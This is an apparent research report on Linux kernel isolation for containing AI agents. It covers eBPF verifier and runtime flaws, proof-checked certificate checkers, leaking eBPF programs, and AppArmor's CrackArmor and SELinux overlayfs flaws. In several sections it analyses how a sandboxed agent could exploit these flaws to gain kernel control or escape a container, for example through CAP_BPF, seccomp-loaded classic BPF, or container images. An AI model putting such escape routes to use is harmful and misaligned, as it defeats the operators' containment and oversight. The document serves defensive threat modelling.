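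OSV's *CVE-2021-3490* (2021) rates the flaw's severity as 7.8 out of 10 and the privileges needed to exploit it as low. An ordinary account was enough to exploit it if the machine let ordinary users load eBPF programs.

### CVE-2022-23222: an incomplete list

The second error concerned pointers that may be null. The verifier's rules ban arithmetic on them because, after arithmetic, a test for null would no longer show whether the lookup had succeeded. If a program adds 8 to null, for example, the result is 8, which isn't null but also isn't the address of anything the program may use.

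"Map value or null" is one of several nullable types. The verifier enforced the ban by comparing a pointer's type with a list of types on which arithmetic was forbidden, but developers had introduced some nullable types without adding them to that list. A program could therefore do arithmetic on these pointers before checking whether they were null. The verifier's record then no longer matched the real address, even if the verifier had calculated every range correctly.

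The flaw affected Linux 5.8 to 5.15.14, and local users could exploit it to gain root privileges on systems that let them use eBPF. For newer kernels, developers replaced the separate nullable types with a single "may be null" mark that can go on any pointer type. The verifier now refuses arithmetic on any pointer with this mark, so developers no longer have to add each new nullable type to a list. Older supported kernels received a smaller patch that added the missing checks.

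### CVE-2026-98041: half an address

The third error came from two decisions that were each reasonable when developers made them. In December 2018, developers were reviewing a proposal for new eBPF instructions that compare only the lower 32 bits of a register. Wang (2018), in *bpf: verifier support JMP32*, adapted the verifier to these instructions but left out some shortcuts for comparing pointers, reasoning that the new instructions "won't be generated for" those cases. This did no harm at the time, because the verifier treated the outcome of such a comparison as unknown and examined both paths.

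A later change made the verifier more efficient. If a program tests whether a pointer is null and the verifier already knows it is a valid address, the verifier can skip the path for a null pointer. This is correct when the program compares all 64 bits, but the new code treated 32-bit comparisons the same way. The lower 32 bits of a valid address can all be zero, just as the last six digits of 7,000,000 are. In that case, the program takes a path that the verifier has never examined.

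Zingerman fixed the error by adding seven lines that make the verifier treat a 32-bit comparison involving a pointer as undecided. Nicholas Carlini reported the problem and suggested the fix. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes Carlini as an Anthropic research scientist who has used the company's coding agent to find several flaws in the Linux kernel. Zingerman's note doesn't mention how Carlini found this one.

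According to vuln.today's *Ebpf*, which listed the flaw on 25 September 2026, an attacker needs either a capability that permits loading eBPF programs or a machine where the administrator allows everyone to use eBPF. The listing mentions no public exploit, known attacks or affected versions. Kernels from Linux 5.8 until the fix are probably affected, because the change that Zingerman identifies as the source of the error went into that version in 2020. The listed severity of 7.0 looks slightly too low, since the ratings beside it give a score of 7.8.

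Wang was presumably thinking of compilers, which have no reason to compare half a pointer, but an attacker can write the instructions by hand. The same listing includes four other verifier flaws from September, one of which also mixes up 32 and 64 bits. The verifier stored a 64-bit size in a 32-bit field, and could record about 4 gigabytes of usable memory for a much smaller area.

### Why distributions closed eBPF to ordinary users

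Linux once let any user load a limited kind of eBPF program, a filter for network packets, so any error in the verifier could let an ordinary user take control of the kernel. Since Linux 4.4, administrators have had a setting to block this access. A value of 0 lets ordinary users load eBPF programs, 1 blocks them until the machine restarts, and 2 blocks them but lets an administrator restore access. *Re: Linux kernel: eBPF vulnerabilities* (Obenour, 2025) reproduces the kernel's explanation of a build option that makes 2 the default. This option is on by default.

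That explanation is about speculative execution and doesn't mention verifier bugs. In speculative execution, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can leave traces in the processor's cache from which a program can infer secrets. A verifier that correctly follows every path the program can actually take may still miss what the processor does on a wrongly predicted path. Closing eBPF to ordinary users protects against both verifier bugs and speculative execution attacks.

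*[RESEND][REGRESSION][SECURITY] bpf, s390*, a report from July 2026, describes a test in which an ordinary user with no capabilities became root on Linux 6.18.38 on s390x, IBM's mainframe architecture. The test required the administrator to have opened eBPF to ordinary users by setting the value to 0. The verifier and the compiler that translates eBPF into machine code were built on different assumptions about what the upper half of a register would contain. Even if the verifier's analysis is correct, a program can be unsafe when the compiler produces something different from what the verifier analysed.

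This is why Red Hat gives some verifier flaws a fairly modest rating. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* describes one of them, an error in pruning. The verifier tracks relationships between registers, such as one always being 10 more than another. If a later check in the program shows that the second is less than 8, the verifier can conclude that the first is less than 18. But when deciding whether a saved record covered a new path, the verifier could confuse this relationship with one in which the first register was 10 more than some unrelated register. It might then skip a path on which the conclusion was false.

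Red Hat rates this flaw "Moderate", with a score of 6.4, because only root can use eBPF on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-53081* (2026) rates the required privileges for the same flaw as low and the attack as easier. Ratings also differ for a flaw in which the verifier assumed that certain kernel functions left a piece of memory unchanged. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45903* lists Red Hat's score as 6.7, with high privileges required, and the US database's score as 7.1, with low privileges required.

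Red Hat's reasoning is sound for its own default settings. But the rating is based on who can reach the bug under those settings, so an operator who has reopened eBPF shouldn't rely on it. In August 2025 the security researcher known as Solar Designer asked on a private list for Linux distributions whether any of them still left eBPF open by default, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence, but it fits Red Hat's account.

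### When the defender loads the programs

Exploiting any of the three errors requires loading a program designed to do so. In a system like ActPlane, the defender loads the programs and the agent runs under them. An agent without the right to load eBPF programs can't exploit the errors directly. OpenShell's seccomp filter also blocks the system call for loading eBPF programs. The long history of verifier bugs is therefore a weaker argument against this use of eBPF than it might seem.

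A verifier error matters more if the agent has some privileges but not all of them. The Linux capability CAP_BPF lets software such as monitoring tools load eBPF programs without all of root's powers. An operator might give it to a container and then let an agent work there. The verifier should limit that agent to programs that are safe for the kernel's memory, but an error in the verifier might let the agent take over the kernel. For that operator, Red Hat's "Moderate" rating understates the risk. An agent with root on the host has less need of a verifier error, since it can remove the defender's programs.

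The defender's own programs can also crash the machine without any attacker. Mei (2026), in *bpf*, a message to the kernel's eBPF developers, reported that a BPF LSM program attached to one networking hook could do this by returning a refusal. The hook's caller couldn't handle refusals, and the kernel hadn't checked whether the program could return one. Mei's team found the error with a fuzzer, a tool that tries huge numbers of unusual inputs. Mei's report contradicts Findlay and colleagues' assurance that errors in a policy program won't harm the system.

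A crash at least stops the agent too. A memory error that the verifier missed in a non-malicious policy program would be more worrying, because the agent supplies much of what such a program examines, including file names and network traffic, and might be able to trigger the error by choosing the right input. This seems unlikely for the three flaws above, since they involve combinations of instructions that a normal policy would rarely need. But errors do occur in the parts of the verifier that policies use. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a medium-severity error in the bounds that the verifier assigns to a return value in LSM programs.

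Defenders can also use eBPF to guard against attacks on eBPF. Rosucci studied existing exploits, including CVE-2021-3490, and developed countermeasures. He concludes that BPF LSM policies, custom kernel modules and Tetragon, a security tool built on eBPF, can all reduce the threat, though they differ in coverage and ease of installation. These defences have to stop the exploit before it gains control of kernel memory.

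Updating the kernel promptly is probably more useful. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009*, which describes another pruning error, specifically advises platforms that use a lot of eBPF to install kernel security updates.

### The eleven flaws reported in 2025, and the question of classic BPF

On 19 July 2025, someone using the name Van1sh reported "two critical zero-day vulnerabilities" in eBPF to the kernel's security team, but listed eleven. They supposedly included a way to escape containers and a pruning error that let an ordinary user become root. Van1sh claimed to have working exploits with success rates of 52% to 95%. Solar Designer (2025) published the summaries in *Re: Linux kernel: eBPF vulnerabilities* once the maximum period of secrecy had passed, and asked in September what had happened to them.

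Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, had put the question to the eBPF maintainers. Tarreau (2025) reported in the same thread that they had concluded none of the eleven was a security issue and had made no fix. In his short message, he doesn't explain whether the bugs didn't exist or were real but harmless.

Solar Designer then came to doubt that the eleven flaws had ever existed, and suspected that a language model had written at least part of the report. He pointed to small inconsistencies, such as a flaw with a severity score of 7.5 in a group labelled "8.5+". Nobody in the thread proved his suspicion. Still, the maintainers flatly rejected the claims and no technical details are public, so the eleven flaws shouldn't count as evidence against the verifier. Solar Designer thought that some similar bugs probably remained, but he considered them unimportant for security where ordinary users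 can't load eBPF programs.

In the thread, Obenour asked whether anyone could exploit the flaws through classic BPF, the older form that seccomp uses. Ordinary users can nearly always load classic BPF programs, because much software uses seccomp to restrict itself and no sensible security guide would recommend turning that off. Solar Designer repeated the question in September, but nobody seems to have answered it.

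Errors in the eBPF verifier mostly do not affect classic BPF programs. Classic BPF is a much simpler language, without the kind of pointers involved in the 2022 and 2026 errors. According to the kernel documentation, classic BPF also has its own checker, and seccomp programs then go through a second one. A classic program therefore never reaches the code that contained the three errors.

The kernel's compiler, however, can also translate classic BPF into machine code. In July 2026 developers published a change that protects against JIT spraying, an attack that loads many small programs to fill the kernel's memory with machine code useful to the attacker. OSV's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026) explains that the kernel packs small programs together and reuses a program's space after removing it. The processor may still hold a prediction about where the old program would jump, and could apply it to the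 new one. The kernel can now clear these predictions before reusing the space.

In *CVE-2026-64508*, Red Hat gives its usual reason for limited concern, that ordinary users can't load eBPF programs. That reason doesn't cover classic BPF, which the developers evidently had in mind, since Radix Linux's *kernel/linux.git/arch/arm64/net, branch v7.2-rc2* (2026) lists a change titled "Restrict JIT predictor flush to cBPF" (classic BPF). The change is extra protection for the kernel, and the published description doesn't report a working attack. But an agent in a sandbox can usually add seccomp filters to its own processes, unless the sandbox forbids it, so it may be able to put classic BPF programs through the kernel's compiler even where it can't use eBPF at all.

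## Ten years of recorded eBPF defects, and attempts to prove eBPF safe

Three errors don't show how often the verifier fails or whether it contains most of eBPF's defects. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected the eBPF defects recorded from 2016 to 2025 by developers, by testers and in databases. Fewer than a fifth were in the verifier, and about two thirds were in code that runs after a program has passed the verifier. A defender's own programs use that code constantly, so these defects matter even if an agent can't load eBPF programs.

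### How the researchers counted

Chen and colleagues collected 11,388 raw records from the kernel's history of code changes, the US vulnerability database, and syzbot, which continuously runs a fuzzer on the kernel and reports crashes. They used scripts to search each record for signs that the fault was in eBPF itself, such as the files that a fix had changed, and two researchers reviewed the doubtful cases. After discarding irrelevant records and merging those that pointed to the same fix, they had 2,766 defects. The final dataset seems fairly clean, since 96.7% of the 600 records they checked by hand were correct and about 5% of a sample of 200 fixes were duplicates.

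They then assigned each defect to a part of eBPF. The runtime is the code that supports a program while it runs. It includes the maps, the code that attaches programs to events, and the helpers, which are kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. The JIT (just-in-time) compiler translates an accepted program into machine code. Userspace here means the official tools that run outside the kernel and build and load programs.

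| Part of eBPF | Defects | Share of 2,766 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| JIT compiler | 222 | 8% |
| Userspace tools | 172 | 6% |

These figures add up to 2,765, one fewer than the total. Another breakdown in the same paper adds up to 2,234, with 70.6% in the runtime and 17.4% in the verifier. The proportions are similar in both, so they are more reliable than the exact numbers.

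The researchers also sorted the defects by type, using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The largest group, with 735 defects, is errors in which code uses memory it shouldn't. Another 331 are race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of two simultaneous operations. Assigning these types involves some judgement. When the researchers labelled the database entries with the official labels hidden, their labels matched the official ones 81% of the time, and most mismatches were between closely related types.

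### What goes wrong after a program passes the verifier

One of the paper's examples is a compiler defect on LoongArch, a processor architecture from the Chinese company Loongson. The compiler keeps an eBPF program's results in one processor register, but ordinary kernel functions return theirs in another, so the compiler added an instruction after each call to a kernel function to copy the result across. It also added that instruction after calls to the program's own subroutines, which had already put their results in the right register, so the copy replaced a correct value with a wrong one. One of the kernel's own test programs used the wrong value as an address and crashed the machine. As with the flaw on IBM mainframes, the verifier's analysis was correct but the compiled program didn't match it.

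Runtime defects are more varied. One from 2022 occurred when the kernel ran out of memory while detaching an eBPF program from a control group, the facility that rations resources among processes. To undo the detachment, the kernel put the program's entry back on a list, but it then freed the entry anyway. The list now pointed to memory that the kernel could reuse, and the next operation to follow that pointer would read whatever was there.

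Another defect could freeze the machine. The kernel uses locks to stop two processors from changing the same data at once. Developers had written the locking code for a table of network connections assuming that no hardware interrupt would need the lock, but eBPF programs can use that table during a hardware interrupt. Two processors could then each wait forever for a lock that the other held.

A third example involves a feature added in Linux 6.4, which receives large network packets in several pieces without copying them. If an eBPF program shortened a packet by removing its last piece entirely, the kernel tried to release that piece as ordinary memory and crashed. The release code had worked until eBPF gave programs a new way to reach it.

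Chen and colleagues studied 642 defects closely and found that three kinds accounted for almost half of them: 135 timing and locking errors, 100 flaws in other parts of the kernel that eBPF exposed, and 80 errors in tracking when an object was still in use. The verifier can do little about any of these because it examines a program's instructions before it runs, and cannot determine what locks another processor will hold or whether memory will run out.

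The runtime is also bigger than the verifier or the compiler. The researchers measured 19,568 blocks of code in the main eBPF files of Linux 5.10, of which 64% belong to the runtime, 27% to the verifier and 9% to the compiler. These figures are fairly close to each component's share of the defects. The comparison is rough because it uses one kernel version and one processor type, but it suggests that the runtime isn't unusually defect-prone for its size.

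Most agents can't load eBPF programs, but the runtime defects make that less reassuring for someone containing an agent. A runtime defect can affect a program that a defender wrote in good faith, and if the defect depends on timing, an agent the program controls might trigger it just by taking the right actions at the right moment.

### A fix is weak evidence of an exploit

The total of 2,766 is still a poor measure of how many ways there are to break out of a sandbox. Fixes in the kernel's code history account for 88.2% of the defects, while only 197 come from the vulnerability database and 130 from syzbot. A fix shows that a developer found something wrong, but doesn't show that anyone could use it to gain privileges. The LoongArch error, the locking error and the packet error all crash or freeze the machine, which stops the agent too. The count also depends on how developers describe and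 divide up their fixes, and it leaves out undiscovered defects.

*SoK*, a 2025 survey of eBPF memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, reports that the verifier has more entries in the public vulnerability catalogue than any other part of eBPF. This is probably because a verifier error can give an attacker control of kernel memory, so it is more likely to be listed than a rare crash.

Huang and colleagues also select and classify defects differently. They leave out timing errors, the largest group in Chen's closer study, and tend to attribute the defect to the verifier whenever it accepts a harmful program. In one of their cases, two helpers took a pointer to a block of memory, but their descriptions gave the verifier no size to check the pointer against, so it skipped the check. One could reasonably attribute that defect to either the verifier or the helpers.

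Automated testing doesn't show how many defects remain. Chen and colleagues ran syzkaller, the testing tool behind syzbot, on Linux 5.10 for 72 hours. It tried about 140 million inputs and reached 47% of the code in the verifier's main file and 53% in the compiler's. It found three kinds of crash, all with the same cause in one type of map, and none in the verifier or compiler. The researchers' dataset lists 514 defects for that kernel version.

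Part of the reason is that few of Syzkaller's inputs got an eBPF program past the verifier. Syzkaller keeps an input if it reaches new code. Of the 4,165 inputs it kept, only 642 tried to load an eBPF program, and only 368 of those passed the verifier. Syzkaller also looks mainly for crashes, and a verifier that wrongly accepts a program doesn't crash. A run that finds no bugs is therefore poor evidence that the verifier is sound.

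### What auditors and surveyors concluded

The eBPF Foundation also hired the security company NCC Group to review the verifier's source code, according to the Linux Foundation's *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*. The auditors had to work out which properties the verifier is meant to establish, then searched its main logic for ways around them. They concluded that eBPF's developers were highly effective at finding bugs and efficient at fixing them. This conclusion is about maintenance, so we can't infer from it how many bugs remain. The audit treats the verifier as only one part of eBPF's security, which also depends on the privileges a user needs to load a program.

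Mulligan's *Strengthening eBPF Security* describes a review by the security company STAR Labs of the eBPF compilers and the assumptions they share with the verifier. The reviewers found no standalone vulnerability in the compilers for x86-64, arm64 and riscv64, which cover most servers. But they made 14 findings, eight of them high-risk, including ways to bypass the verifier, leaks of kernel memory and a race condition that could corrupt it. When Mulligan wrote, developers had fixed only two, both low-risk, and were still working on the rest.

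Huang and colleagues are less satisfied with privilege restrictions, arguing that they are optional, that vendors want ordinary users to be able to load programs, and that unprivileged users can opt out. The last claim is misleading, since an administrator controls the setting and the major distributions appear to block unprivileged eBPF by default. Their stronger argument is that limited privileges don't make a verifier error harmless, which is the risk of giving CAP_BPF to an agent's container.

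Their survey compared 12 defences, including the verifier, and rated none as fully covering any category of memory error. Several research systems confine an eBPF program to its own region of memory, either by rewriting its instructions or by using protection features in the processor. This stops the program from writing directly to the rest of the kernel, but it can still pass a bad pointer to a helper, which runs outside the confined region with full access. Helpers mostly don't check what they receive, because their developers assumed the verifier had already done so.

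Checking every memory access while a program runs would catch more, but would slow down programs chosen for their speed. Huang and colleagues measured how many accesses need a check. They analysed 157 publicly available eBPF programs and could not prove the safety of between 1.62% and 3.74% of their memory operations, an average of 37 to 85 per program. The figure for a set of ordinary C programs was 8.81%. The eBPF figure is a range because some information about the kernel data that the programs use was missing. When the researchers added some of it, the upper figure fell to 1.74%.

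An operation on this list may still be safe, since the analysis only failed to rule out a problem. There are so few that checking only these looks practical. *Research Update* (Ryan Huang, 2026) describes ePass, a project that goes in this direction by adding run-time enforcement that works with the verifier. It targets properties that are hard to establish in advance, such as whether a helper's arguments are valid.

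### Programs that carry their own proofs

A more ambitious remedy is to prove mathematically that the checks are correct. This is hard to do for the whole verifier because it is large and keeps changing. *Formal Verification of the Linux Kernel eBPF Verifier Range Analysis* (Bhat and Shacham, 2022) puts it at over 14,000 lines, and Huang and colleagues count more than 22,000 in Linux 6.11. Researchers have had more success with parts of it. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) notes that the tool Agni now checks range calculations as part of the verifier's regular testing. Agni translates the kernel's code into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a case where the calculated range is wrong. That should help with errors in the bounds, like the one from 2021, but not with a pointer type missing from a list.

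Proof-carrying eBPF lets whoever loads a program supply a proof that it is safe. It is meant to address the verifier's rejection of many safe programs. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes some data at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then writes more in whatever space is left. If the first write takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and may take up to 500, so it can never pass the end. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting point and length separately, each as a value between 0 and 800. It calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

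With proof-carrying eBPF, the verifier instead writes a formula stating that the program reaches the second write and that the write goes past byte 800. A solver outside the kernel then tries to show that the formula contradicts itself. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate, a list of small logical steps that ends in the contradiction. The certificate for this example has 33 steps. A checker inside the kernel goes through them, and if each follows from the earlier ones, the verifier accepts the write and moves on.

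Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF both leave the finding to a solver outside the kernel. The kernel only checks the resulting proof, called a certificate. In BCF, the kernel pauses while the solver works, whereas in Proof-Carrying BPF the compiler prepares the certificates in advance. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver in either system, since a bad certificate should fail the check.

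Safety then depends on the checker. BCF's was about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while trying to describe it formally. One bug let certain steps through without any check, so the kernel accepted whatever the certificate claimed. Those steps made up 7.2% of the steps in the certificates that BCF's developers had used to evaluate it. Of the other bugs, six were faulty rules of reasoning, four were missing checks on a step's inputs, and two were memory errors in the checker's code.

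One of the faulty rules simplifies a comparison between two products that share a factor. In ordinary arithmetic, if 2 × *y* is less than 2 × *x*, then *y* is less than *x*. But a signed 8-bit number can only hold values from −128 to 127, so 2 × 64 wraps around to −128. That makes 2 × 64 less than 2 × 0, although 64 is not less than 0. The rule is correct only if the result has enough bits to hold the full product, and BCF's checker didn't require that.

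In logic, one false statement is enough to prove anything. Cai and colleagues used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted as a refutation of any formula, including one that is always true. An attacker could have attached such a certificate to an unsafe program. BCF requires kernel patches, so the bugs presumably don't affect ordinary machines. But they show that a component added to the kernel to make eBPF more capable can introduce errors of its own.

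### What Keel proves

In November 2026, Cai and colleagues released Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker. They first wrote the checker in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory. The kernel can't run Lean, so they also produced a C version of about 6,600 lines and proved three things about it.

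- It accepts a certificate only if the Lean version would.
- It never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and it frees all the memory it uses.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input, so a hostile certificate can't stall the kernel.

These results hold for every possible certificate, including malicious ones, even if the kernel runs out of memory during the check. The proof connecting the C version to the Lean version is 52,398 lines long. The researchers used the AI systems Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, to help write the checker and its proofs. Lean checks every step of a proof regardless of who wrote it, so the AI help is no reason to doubt the proofs.

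Of 1,588 compiled eBPF files, kernels with Keel, the verified checker, loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362 as kernels with BCF's checker. Keel took less time overall than BCF's checker, and about half as long on the largest certificates. It also handled 64 million altered certificates without crashing, and it rejects the forged ones.

However, the proof covers only the checker. Cai and colleagues say they still have to trust the verifier, which writes the formula. If the formula describes the wrong danger, Keel will only confirm that this other danger can't occur. They also have to trust their definitions of computer arithmetic and of C, their assumptions about seven kernel functions that Keel calls, the 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. The proof doesn't cover the JIT compiler or the runtime, which together contain three quarters of the defects Chen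 recorded.

Proof-carrying eBPF is also meant to get safe programs accepted, while defenders worry about unsafe programs being accepted. The verifier requires a certificate only when it would otherwise reject a program. In the 2021 error, it used outdated bounds and accepted an unsafe access without needing a certificate, so even a perfect certificate checker would not have helped. Keel is more useful as evidence that researchers can now verify a substantial piece of kernel code completely. If AI tools keep making long proofs easier to produce, somebody might do the same for more of the verifier, though they would have to update the proofs every time the code changed.

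### Accepted programs that leak kernel memory

Even a perfect verifier would accept some programs with security flaws, because it isn't designed to prevent all of them. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) found nine examples in published eBPF programs. Heimdall uses a language model to translate programs from C into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. To check the translation, it analyses the compiled versions of both programs and uses a solver to determine whether any input could make them behave differently. A difference means either that the model made a mistake or that the Rust version has corrected a bug in the original.

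Heimdall could eventually prove a translation equivalent for 109 of 115 programs. It also found the nine bugs, each in a different program that the verifier had accepted. Developers have since fixed eight of them.

At least four of the bugs exposed kernel memory that the programs weren't meant to share, and two of those revealed addresses of kernel code. One was in bashreadline, which reports the commands people type into the bash shell. For each command, its eBPF program fills in an 84-byte record and sends it out of the kernel. The program didn't clear the record first, so after a short command the unused part still held the memory's previous contents, including addresses of kernel code. The other was in filetop, which reports file activity. It copied 4,096 bytes for every filename, however short, and so picked up about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory.

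These addresses are useful to an attacker because the kernel loads at a random location each time the machine starts, so that someone who finds a memory error doesn't know which addresses to target. Dasu and colleagues worked out the location from either leak. Such a leak doesn't let an agent out of a sandbox on its own. The data goes to the monitoring tool, which normally runs with high privileges, so an agent would have to obtain the tool's raw data and also find a second bug to exploit.

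The verifier worked as designed in both cases. It lets sufficiently privileged users load programs that read memory they haven't initialized, as bashreadline did, so the developer has to be careful. With filetop, it could confirm that the destination had room for 4,096 bytes, but nothing in the compiled program showed how long the filename was supposed to be.

Another of the nine bugs is closer to a mistake that a policy for agents might contain. BMC, a program that speeds up a popular data cache, attaches to two kinds of networking hook. Returning 2 makes the kernel let a packet through at one hook and drop it at the other. BMC used the first meaning at the second hook, so it discarded some packets it was meant to pass. The verifier accepts any whole number at that hook. In Rust, the two sets of codes can have different types, so the compiler would reject code that mixes them up. But neither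 Rust nor Heimdall can check whether a policy should have let a packet through, because neither is given a description of what the policy is for.

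## Two tests of Linux security modules: AppArmor's flaws and an exploit SELinux stopped

AppArmor and SELinux are ordinary kernel code that doesn't depend on the eBPF verifier or runtime, and distributions have used them to confine programs for more than a decade. In March 2026, the security company Qualys published nine flaws in AppArmor, some of which let an ordinary user become root. In May, Red Hat reported that SELinux had stopped an exploit on a machine with a vulnerable kernel, even after the tester had relaxed most of the other protections.

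### How an ordinary user could change AppArmor's rules

AppArmor confines a program with a profile, which lists the files, network access and capabilities it may use. AppArmor is on by default in Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE. An administrator can load, replace or remove profiles on a running system by writing to AppArmor's control files.

Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026), named after Qualys' term for the nine flaws, explains the central one. Any process could open AppArmor's control files for writing, and the kernel checked for administrator rights only when data was written. Even then, it checked the process writing the data, which wasn't necessarily the one that had opened the file. So if an ordinary user could get a privileged program to write the user's data to a control file, AppArmor accepted the change.

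This is a confused-deputy problem, in which a program with wide rights misuses them on behalf of someone with fewer. Suppose an office's facilities desk changes the lock on any door if a manager hands in a form. The desk checks the badge of the person handing in the form, but not who filled it in. An employee slips a form into a pile of papers that a manager is taking to the desk. The manager hands in the whole pile with a genuine badge, so the desk follows its rule and changes the lock.

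The manager in Qualys' demonstration was su, a standard program for switching between accounts that runs with root's rights. Ubuntu points out that su works only for someone who knows an account's password, so background services, which usually have no password, couldn't exploit the flaw this way. An AI agent running under a developer's account would have needed the developer's password. A tight AppArmor profile on the agent would probably have hindered the attack too, since the agent would have had to open the control files and run su.

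A user who controlled the profiles could do a lot of damage without touching the kernel's memory. Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) lists three attacks: removing the profiles that protect system services, locking everyone out by loading a profile that stops the remote-login service from working, and getting around Ubuntu's restrictions on user namespaces. Ubuntu uses AppArmor to limit which programs may create a user namespace with full capabilities, because many kernel exploits begin that way, but a user who could write profiles could grant that permission.

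Qualys also found a way to become root by adding a restriction to a trusted program. Some programs start with root's rights and give them up before doing anything risky. An AppArmor profile can deny such a program the capability it needs to change users, so its attempt to give up root's rights fails. In one situation, the administrators' tool sudo carried on after this failure and started a mail program as root. The attack required a mail server that Ubuntu no longer installs by default, and Ubuntu says the attack affected only two releases. An AI tool from ZeroPath had already found the mistake in sudo, and sudo's maintainer fixed it in November 2025. Still, the attack shows that taking rights away from a trusted program can be dangerous when an attacker chooses which rights.

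### Errors in the code that reads the profiles

The other eight flaws are in how AppArmor's kernel code reads and manages profiles. Normally only root can load a profile, so an attacker would gain little from these flaws beyond the root access needed to exploit them. But the confused-deputy flaw let ordinary users reach this code.

Abbasi's *CrackArmor* matches the eleven CVE numbers, which identify published vulnerabilities, to the eleven patches that fix the nine flaws. Ubuntu assigns CVE-2026-23269 to the other of the two read errors, but its account otherwise agrees with Abbasi's.

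| Flaw | CVE numbers | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confused deputy in policy management | CVE-2026-23268 | Loading, replacing and removing profiles |
| Use of memory after the kernel has freed it | CVE-2026-23410, CVE-2026-23411 | Becoming root |
| Freeing the same memory twice | CVE-2026-23408 | Becoming root |
| Reading past the end of a buffer | CVE-2026-23406 | Reading up to 64 KB of kernel memory |
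| Missing limit on a table in a profile | CVE-2026-23407 | Limited reads and writes outside the table |
| Missing limit on a starting position in a profile | CVE-2026-23269 | Reading outside the intended memory |
| Unlimited nesting of profiles | CVE-2026-23404, CVE-2026-23405 | Crashing the machine |
| Endless loop while checking a profile | CVE-2026-23409 | Denial of service |
| Failure to release memory | CVE-2026-23403 | Using up the machine's memory |

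Qualys turned two of the memory errors into working exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. It exploited the use of freed memory on Ubuntu 24.04 and Debian 13, and the double free on Debian 13. Each exploit succeeded despite a hardening feature that the distribution enables to make such attacks less reliable. Ubuntu says the writes outside the table could in theory give an attacker control of the kernel, but nobody has demonstrated this.

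The distinction between the confused-deputy flaw and the memory errors matters most for containers. On a machine that runs no containers, Ubuntu says, the memory errors are harmless without the confused-deputy flaw. But if a machine runs containers from images that an attacker controls, the attacker can reach the memory errors without su or any similar program. Many agents run in containers, so the password requirement gives less protection than it first seems to. Ubuntu says the memory errors could theoretically let an attacker escape from a container, though nobody had demonstrated this when the page appeared. Abbasi makes the stronger claim that the flaws break container isolation, but Ubuntu's account fits the published demonstrations better.

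Abbasi also reports that the flaws affected over 12.6 million systems. This is the number of enterprise Linux systems with AppArmor enabled by default, according to Qualys' own inventory product. Most of them were probably vulnerable, since the flaws go back to Linux 4.11, released in 2017, but the figure doesn't show how many had untrusted users who could have exploited the flaws. It also leaves out machines Qualys doesn't track.

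Abbasi is right that CrackArmor was an error in AppArmor's implementation and doesn't discredit mandatory access control, but operators have to run the implementation. AppArmor runs with full kernel privileges and has to interpret complicated profiles, so a mistake in it can be as serious as a mistake in any driver. Qualys says an essay by the security researcher Jann Horn, "Mitigations are attack surface, too", inspired its advisory. On a vulnerable Ubuntu machine, an ordinary user had a route to root that wouldn't have existed without AppArmor.

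### Eight months to a fix

On 10 July 2025, Qualys sent its first findings to Ubuntu's security team and to AppArmor's developers at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. It received the first patches on 17 February 2026, after writing twice to say it was worried about the lack of progress. The patches went through five versions, and an incomplete one delayed the planned announcement by more than a week. Kernel developers published the final patches on 12 March 2026.

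Johansen (2026), who leads AppArmor's development, wrote in *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately* that the only complete remedies were updating the kernel or disabling AppArmor. Ubuntu also released new versions of su and sudo, which operators could install without restarting the machine. These blocked the known attack routes on ordinary hosts but did not protect containers, for which Ubuntu called the kernel update the only available remedy.

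The flaws had no CVE numbers for the first few days. The kernel's developers usually assign them a week or two after a fix reaches a stable release, so that people who update regularly are already safe. The University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor* (2026) still listed none as of 16 March, and Abbasi reported the full set on 1 April. An operator who relies on CVE numbers to decide what to patch could have missed the flaws while their details were public.

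Disabling AppArmor would have been a poor long-term answer. In May, researchers disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws that also let an ordinary user become root. One flaw requires user namespaces, and Mondoo, a security company, notes that Ubuntu can block it through AppArmor. The other doesn't require them, so AppArmor's restriction alone wasn't enough to protect Ubuntu. But a similar restriction could have stopped the attack on a system without the second flaw's vulnerable code.

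### SELinux and Landlock have weaknesses too

The University of Toronto's advisory lists systems based on SELinux, such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Android, as unaffected by the nine CrackArmor flaws. But SELinux has flaws of its own. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46054* describes one involving overlayfs, a filesystem that combines several layers of files into one view. Containers often use overlayfs so that many of them can share the same base layer.

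When a process uses a file through overlayfs, SELinux is supposed to check both that the process may use the file it sees and that whoever set up the layers had sufficient rights to the file underneath. SELinux didn't enforce this properly when a program mapped a file into its memory or changed its permissions on that memory. A local attacker could therefore reach files that the policy should have protected. OSV's *CVE-2026-46054* (2026), published on 27 May, rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. Developers fixed it partly by extending the LSM framework, which hadn't offered a check that SELinux needed.

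This SELinux flaw is less serious than CrackArmor, since the published description mentions unauthorised file access but not root access. In CrackArmor, an attacker used AppArmor's own code to gain rights, whereas here SELinux failed to apply its policy completely. The SELinux flaw could still matter as much to someone trying to keep an agent away from private files.

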